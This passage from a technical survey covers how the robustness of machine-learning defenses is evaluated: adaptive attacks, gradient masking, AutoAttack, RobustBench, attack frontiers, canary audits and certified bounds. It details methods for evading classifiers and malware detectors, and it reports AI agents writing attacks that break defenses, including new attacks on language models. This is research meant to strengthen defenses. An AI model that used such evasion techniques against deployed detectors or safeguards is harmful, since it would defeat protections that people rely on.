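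Some designers mask gradients on purpose. The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's scores jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, smoothed the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the input. With 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

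The original results contained a hint of the problem. Attacks designed to minimize L2 distance did almost as well as attacks designed for L∞, even though the test used an L∞ budget. The designers had also run the attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

Masking can happen by accident. Another defense applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which mathematically equals y. Computing it made the gradients unstable, and attacks broke the defense once this step was removed.

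### Detectors and attackers who know about them

Some defenses try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. They started with an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and tries only to fool the classifier, then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the specific defense.

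One detector was a separate neural network that had learned to tell attacked digits from ordinary ones. It caught 98% of the attacks that ignored it. For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class with the score

$$(D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_i Z_i(x)$$

Here D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm, and the Zᵢ(x) are the classifier's scores for the ten digits. If the highest digit score is 10, the eleventh class scores 12 when D(x) is 0.2 and 7 when D(x) is −0.3, so it has the top score only when the detector raises an alarm. An attack that gives a wrong digit the top score therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change was only about 10% larger than without the detector.

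Some detectors had trouble even with attacks that weren't designed to evade them. One detector examined the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another detector looked for statistical patterns that separate attacked digits from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black until an attack leaves faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, they could detect no difference.

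The most resistant detector ran the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and flagged inputs on which the predictions disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used the eleventh-class method, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting inputs. Their second attack targeted many randomly thinned versions of the network at once and succeeded 98% of the time, so the first attack alone would have made the detector look much better than it was. The average change to an image rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew fivefold but remained invisible.

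### Adaptive attacks that miss the point

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defense papers that test with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and broke every one, although most had been tested with adaptive attacks.

The designers had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. The defense in *The Odds are Odd*, one of the thirteen, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change too much. This detects minimum-norm attacks, which barely cross the boundary, because noise easily changes the label. It also detects PGD, because noise sharply lowers the unusual confidence that PGD produces.

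The detector's designers attacked it with PGD combined with EOT, which keeps the wrong label stable under the noise. But they still maximized the usual loss, so the excessive confidence remained, and they reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and changed the input until its scores matched that image's. The detector caught at most 17% of these attacks. After they added EOT to the new objective, the detector caught none, and the attack fooled the classifier every time.

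Another detector accepts an image only if it passes two tests. Its label must stay the same under random noise, and a gradient attack must be able to change that label within a few steps. Ordinary images usually pass both. The detector's designers tried to evade it with an attack that combined four loss terms, which is hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack that started with a confidently mislabeled image and moved it back along a straight line toward the original. If the image failed the gradient test, they moved it closer to the boundary, and if it failed the noise test, they moved it farther away. This binary search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections.

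The designers could have spotted the problem in their own results. At one budget, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a margin-based loss, although the two losses usually give results within a few points of each other. The designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, so its steps became tiny whenever the classifier was confident.

An adaptive attack can also have a flaw that more searching won't fix. Some defenses train several networks and choose one at random for each input. In 2020, one such defense appeared to raise robust accuracy by about 15 percentage points over ordinary adversarial training. That gain was measured with PGD on the average loss of all the networks, which seems a natural way to handle the randomness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that this attack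 can miss adversarial examples even for ensembles of linear classifiers.

Suppose the defense picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. Their scores are 1 − δ₁ and 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the attacker's changes to two features, and the L2 budget is 1.2. Spending the whole budget on one feature gives scores of −0.2 and 1, so the defense makes a mistake half the time. But the average cross-entropy loss is highest when the attacker divides the budget equally. Each feature then changes by about 0.85, both scores stay at 0.15, and neither classifier makes a mistake:

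| Attack (δ₁, δ₂) | Scores | Average loss | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | −0.2 and 1 | 0.56 | 50% |
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.62 | 0% |

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the overall accuracy. Under this attack, the randomized networks were less robust than a single network with ordinary adversarial training.

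Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. A defense that resists a list of old attacks may have a weakness that none of them exploits.

### The wrong attacker

A defender can test a classifier with an excellent search and still learn little about real attacks. In the linear filter, the message with a score of 10 is 1.43 units from the boundary under L∞. A defender who tests an L∞ budget of 1 will correctly conclude that no attack exists within that budget. But a spammer can still get through by changing the second feature alone by slightly more than 2.5. The adversarially boosted tree ensemble had the same problem, since it gained robustness under L0 but lost it under the other norms.

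A successful attack outside the stated budget doesn't contradict the defender's claim, so Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had chosen. These attacks don't show whether that threat model resembles real attackers.

Tong and colleagues tested this for detectors of malicious PDF files. Most robust training methods assume that the attacker edits the list of features directly and is penalized more for larger changes. But the size of a change is a poor measure of what matters to a malware author. Adding a thousand harmless objects to a file changes many features without affecting the attack, while removing one JavaScript tag changes little but may stop the malware from working.

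They retrained each detector with the iterative method described earlier, in one version on attacks that edited features and in another on EvadeML, which modifies actual files. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects at random, runs each new file in a sandbox to check that it still does harm, and builds on the most promising versions. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML couldn't find a version that fooled the detector:

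| Detector | What it examines | No retraining | Retrained on feature edits | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | File structure | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | File structure | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | File content | 2% | 100% | 96% |

For the two detectors that examine file structure, training on edited features left 30% to 38% of the files open to a real attack. Checking for signs of masked gradients would not have revealed this, because the search had not failed. A designer could have noticed the problem only by attacking with real files or by checking whether the edited features corresponded to files that still worked.

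The PDFRate-R results show that a simplified attacker can be good enough, depending on the features. A version of the detector with yes-or-no features stopped EvadeML completely without retraining, which surprised Tong and colleagues.

Their remedy for the other detectors was to identify conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without disabling the malware. One such feature records a script set to run when the file opens. Once the simulated attacker had to leave these features unchanged, training on edited features worked for the structure-based detectors too. The resulting detectors also resisted several other file-based attacks, unlike those retrained on EvadeML. Training on a real attack is therefore not always best, because a detector can learn patterns specific to one tool.

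### What has held up

Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the claimed accuracy of two of the nine ICLR defenses, both forms of adversarial training. They measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, and PGD training with weight averaging did slightly better against AutoAttack in the 2026 benchmark of fast training methods. Adversarial training has held up, but networks trained this way still mislabel about half of the attacked images at this budget.

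Certificates hold up against stronger attacks because they don't depend on how well any attack searches. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, made such guarantees practical for ImageNet under the L2 norm. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who exceed the perturbation budget or use another norm.

Newer purification defenses use diffusion models, which add noise to the input and then remove it in many small steps. This tends to erase a small adversarial change. It also masks gradients in two ways, through randomness and through a long chain of computations. An attack therefore has to average over the noise and obtain useful gradients through all the denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory and time. High accuracy under an attack that skips either part is weak evidence of robustness, as it was for PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues also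 caution against counting the attacker's extra work as robustness, such as when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

Old attacks still work on new systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on publicly available image models and used the resulting pictures to mislead six commercial AI systems, with success rates of 22% to 100%.

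### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defense. They pointed to AutoAttack, which only partly succeeded against two defenses they had broken completely. AutoAttack runs the same fixed set of attacks on every model. An AI agent can instead read a defense's code and write a new attack for it.

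AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents break defenses. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 preprints, identified 211 varied defenses with public code, and got 51 implementations from 46 papers running. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course that rewrites published ideas as short, clear exercises. The agent gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return attacked versions of the images. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half its normal level.

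In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best agent on real defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Its progress through the task shows where it got stuck:

| Step | Real defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Ordinary programming problems stopped the agent on 20 defenses before it began the attack. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Masked gradients caused many of the later failures. In one case, the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixels, which ran without errors but gave no useful direction. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defense didn't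 noticeably help.

Scores were higher in the final version, which appeared at the ICML conference that July. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defenses. The best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

Not all of the remaining 63% are failures by the agents, because the benchmark includes a few variants of adversarial training whose accuracy even a perfect attack might not halve. PGD training with weight averaging, for instance, kept more than half of its normal accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack wouldn't count as breaking it. The success criterion can also overstate the agents' success, since Carlini and colleagues sometimes ran simplified versions of a defense or used settings that weren't the best.

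These scores are for models from mid-2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, the stage where the March agent failed on the most defenses, so 37% is probably well below what current agents can do. Agents have also begun to improve the attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that started from a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models designed new ones that outperformed them all, though they did much worse without the library.

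## How should robustness be measured when the best attack is unknown?

Designing an attack for a single defense takes time and expertise, and the results are hard to compare because each defense faces a different attack. Testers who want to rank many models therefore run the same attacks on all of them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the set that most testers now use. It combines four attacks and keeps their settings the same for every model.

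### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts PGD's step size as it goes. It starts with steps of twice the budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. In the earlier example where PGD alternates between two points, only every other step raises the loss, so Auto-PGD would shorten the steps.

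One version of Auto-PGD maximizes the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this value, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of DLR once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

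FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, also targets nine classes. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, gets 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. A tester who averaged the attacks' results, or picked the best attack for the whole test set, would miss images that only another attack can break. In a 50-image demonstration in RobustBench's README, the network classified 46 images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of these, and Auto-PGD with DLR then broke one of the remaining 27, so robust accuracy fell from 54% to 52%.

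The differences can be much larger. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack: Mądry and colleagues' network, those of Wang and Zhang (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020), and one with the k-Winners-Take-All defense.

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
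| Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

FAB left the k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy at 79.3%, the same as without an attack. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss made Pang and colleagues' network misclassify only a few images, while the version with the DLR loss made it misclassify all of them.

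Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave all but one a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the designers had used an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and reported a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack described earlier, which Tramèr and colleagues designed for k-Winners-Take-All, left another network of this kind with almost no accuracy.

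### The leaderboard

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To limit the effect of masked gradients, it accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimization loop to classify an input. It also invites adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

In April 2026 the top network for CIFAR-10, at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images and published it in 2024. MeanSparse, also from 2024, ranked second and adds an operation to that network after training. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and would have ranked first, but an attack adapted to the added operation with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%.

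The standard test would also have put the wrong network first on CIFAR-100. RobustBench ranked a 2023 network first with 42.66%, while a MeanSparse version of it fell from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under the adapted attack.

### One budget or a whole curve

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at a single budget ε. *Adversarial Frontiers*, a July 2026 paper by Luca Scionis and colleagues, recommends reporting the whole robustness-perturbation curve ρ(ε), which gives robust accuracy for every budget. With the distances from a minimum-norm attack, ρ(ε) is the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε. (An input that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero.)

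The ranking of two models can change with the attack budget. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network was more robust. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

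How much this matters depends on the attacker. A defender who knows how much attackers can change an input needs only one point on the curve. An attacker allowed very large changes can alter what a picture shows, so one classifier's lead over another at that end of the curve may have little to do with adversarial examples.

Scionis and colleagues also rank models by the area under the curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary model that matches the most robust network on every image. The two networks above score 59.5% and 60.4%. The score avoids choosing a budget, but it hides that each network is clearly better over part of the range of budgets.

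### How close an attack comes to the best of a pool

Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how much a better attack could lower the result. To estimate this, a tester can run a pool of attacks, as Marro and Lombardi did, and keep the smallest distance found for each input. The curve from these distances is called the attack frontier.

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, and attacks A and B find these distances:

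| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With a budget of 2.5, attack A breaks only input 1 and attack B breaks only input 2. Each attack alone therefore gives a robust accuracy of 67%, while the frontier, which counts both inputs as broken, gives 33%.

The optimality index measures how close an attack comes to the frontier over the whole range of budgets:

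$$\text{index}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}(a)}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}(\text{frontier})}$$

Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and each area is the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds has an area of ρ(0)ε₀ and therefore an index of 0, while an attack that matches the frontier has an index of 1.

In the example, ρ(0) = 1 and ε₀ = 4. The area under a curve is the average distance, with any distance above 4 counted as 4. The areas are 7/3 for the frontier, 8/3 for A and 3 for B. A's index is (4 − 8/3)/(4 − 7/3) = 0.8, and B's is (4 − 3)/(4 − 7/3) = 0.6. Running both attacks gives an index of 1.

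But an index of 1 only means that no attack in the pool did better. Suppose input 3 has an adversarial example at distance 2 that neither attack finds. Then the true robust accuracy at a budget of 2.5 is zero, although the combined attack still has an index of 1.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) introduced the index and used it to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD had the highest average index, 97.6%, compared with 62.9% for FGSM. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks would have helped.

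Different software libraries gave very different results for the same attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD had an index of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had about 26%. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could search smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code reached 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, reached 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR loss.

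The limit on passes also affects the ranking. Extra restarts look wasteful with 2,000 passes but might pay off with 20,000.

### Choosing attacks for a fixed computing budget

Scionis and colleagues used the index to assemble their own sets of attacks. They started each set empty and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack raised the average index most per additional pass. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 passes, because further steps rarely improved their results. They chose the sets using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

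The table shows the number of these 13 networks on which the new sets did at least as well as AutoAttack. The left half uses the optimality index, and the right half uses robust accuracy at the budget where testers usually run AutoAttack.

| Norm | Index, 4,000 passes | 8,000 | 12,000 | Accuracy at usual budget, 4,000 passes | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
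| L2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| L∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 passes per image at the usual budget, and far fewer on networks that were easy to break. The new sets were clearly stronger under L2, where at 12,000 passes they lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. Under L∞, the norm that most defenses use, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points.

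The comparison of indexes favors the new sets, because Scionis and colleagues designed them to do well over the whole curve. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets and interpolated between the results.

A set can also have a high index and still miss adversarial examples. On one ImageNet network, the set with 12,000 passes had an index of 99.4% under L∞ but left 33.1% of the images correctly classified at the usual budget. AutoAttack left 32.2%, so it broke some images that the set missed.

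The frontier is also built only from gradient attacks. A frontier built this way could be far too high for the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier isn't reliable for defenses that mask gradients.

### Checks for a failing attack

Testers also check for the signs of a failed attack described earlier. Adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling is not enough, because accuracy can level off well above what it would be under the best attack. Similarly, when Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes on four robust networks, PGD tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached.

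Another check is to remove the limit on the budget, which should bring accuracy to zero. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, one implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images without a limit, which shows that something was wrong. But a weak attack can pass this check. An L1 version of PGD succeeded on every image when the budget was unlimited, yet its optimality index was only 55.6% because it needed much larger changes than the best attacks.

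A third sign of trouble is a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on Pang and colleagues' network and the k-Winners-Take-All network, correctly indicating a problem. This sign was absent on Wang and Zhang's network, where accuracy was 64.2% under Square Attack and 59.1% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. A tester who ran only these two attacks would have seen the expected order and a result close to the published 58.6%, but the full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 29.4%.

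The check also finds smaller problems. On all nine MNIST networks in the main comparison, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% under gradient attacks. That network is still fairly robust, but gradient attacks alone would have overstated its robustness.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two were trained on attacks with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Against attacks with a budget of 0.2, those two had robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2%. But their average losses during the attack followed similar curves, and successive gradients were more closely aligned in the less robust network. Durgule concludes that smooth loss curves and stable gradients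 don't measure robustness, and that the number of steps before the label changes separates the networks better.

The loss curves are weaker evidence than they appear, because Durgule recorded them with a budget of 0.1. At that budget, the robust accuracies of the two networks were 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar curves. The conclusion about gradients is better supported, since the network with poorly aligned gradients was slightly more robust at 0.1 and much more robust at 0.2.

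### Planting mislabeled images

Robust accuracy is an average over the test set, so it doesn't show where a model is weakest. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for weak points by deliberately planting some. Their method borrows from privacy research, where auditors insert unusual records, called canaries, into the training data and test whether the model reveals them.

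The audit has three steps:

1. Choose training images that seem easy to attack, and replace each label with the most likely wrong one.
2. Train the model with its usual defense and check which of the false labels it has learned.
3. For each learned canary, search within the budget for a change that makes the model return the original, correct label.

An adversarially trained network learned 67% of the false labels when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were mislabeled as canaries. The search restored the correct label for 91% of the canaries whose false labels the network had learned. At the same budget, ordinary attacks succeeded on only 37% of correctly classified test images.

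These rates measure different things. A canary's false label contradicts what the network learns from similar images, so a small change to the image may be enough to undo it. The gap doesn't come only from choosing images that are easy to attack. Jung and Szyller also chose canaries at random in a test with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. The search still restored the correct label for 54% of the canaries the network had learned, while ordinary attacks succeeded 39% of the time.

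Jung and Szyller also conclude that the audit reveals differences between defenses with similar robust accuracy. The recovery rate was 91% with standard adversarial training and 64% with TRADES. But the network trained with TRADES had learned 98% of the false labels. The search restored 61% of all planted canaries with standard adversarial training and 63% with TRADES, so most of the difference in recovery rates comes from which false labels each network learned.

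The audit is easier to interpret for certified defenses, because a single successful change within a certified distance would disprove the certificate. Jung and Szyller found no such change for either of the two certified defenses they tested. However, the certificates covered much smaller changes for canaries than for ordinary images. With randomized smoothing, the average certified L2 radius was 0.06 for canaries and 0.45 for ordinary images.

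### Reporting an attack and a certificate together

A tester who has both an attack's result and certificates can report robust accuracy as an interval. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, the solver α,β-CROWN supplied both bounds, which put a current network's robust accuracy between 60.3% and 74.6%.

The two bounds can also come from different tools. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a 2020 MNIST network whose designers had trained it to be easy to certify and had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack left 93.96% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The 10,000 test images then divide as follows:

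| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 162 |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 442 |
| Neither broken nor certified | 64 |
| Certified | 9,332 |

The designers' own attack had left accuracy at 96.38%, so 306 images were still undecided before AutoAttack, neither misclassified under attack nor certified as robust. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better certification method can raise the lower bound. Neither can change the result by more than the number of undecided images.

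Intervals can also show which of two models is more robust. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defense early if its curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established defense's curve after 12,000. More passes can only lower the new defense's curve, so stopping early saves computing time. But the established defense's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further. To prove that one model is more robust, a tester needs a certificate for that model and an attack on the other.

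The certified MNIST network has this proof, with a lower bound of 93.32% on its accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of each of the other eight MNIST networks in the same comparison to 92.83% or less. The certified network is therefore the most robust of the nine on these images at this budget, and no future attack can change that. Another network led in the originally published figures with 97.35%, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 90.85%.

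Most networks at the top of leaderboards are much harder to certify. Without a certificate, the interval for the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench runs from 0% to 73.71%. Training a network to be certifiable can also make it much less accurate. In Jung and Szyller's experiments at the same L∞ budget, a network trained with the certified method CROWN-IBP classified 36% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84% for a network of the same design trained on PGD attacks.
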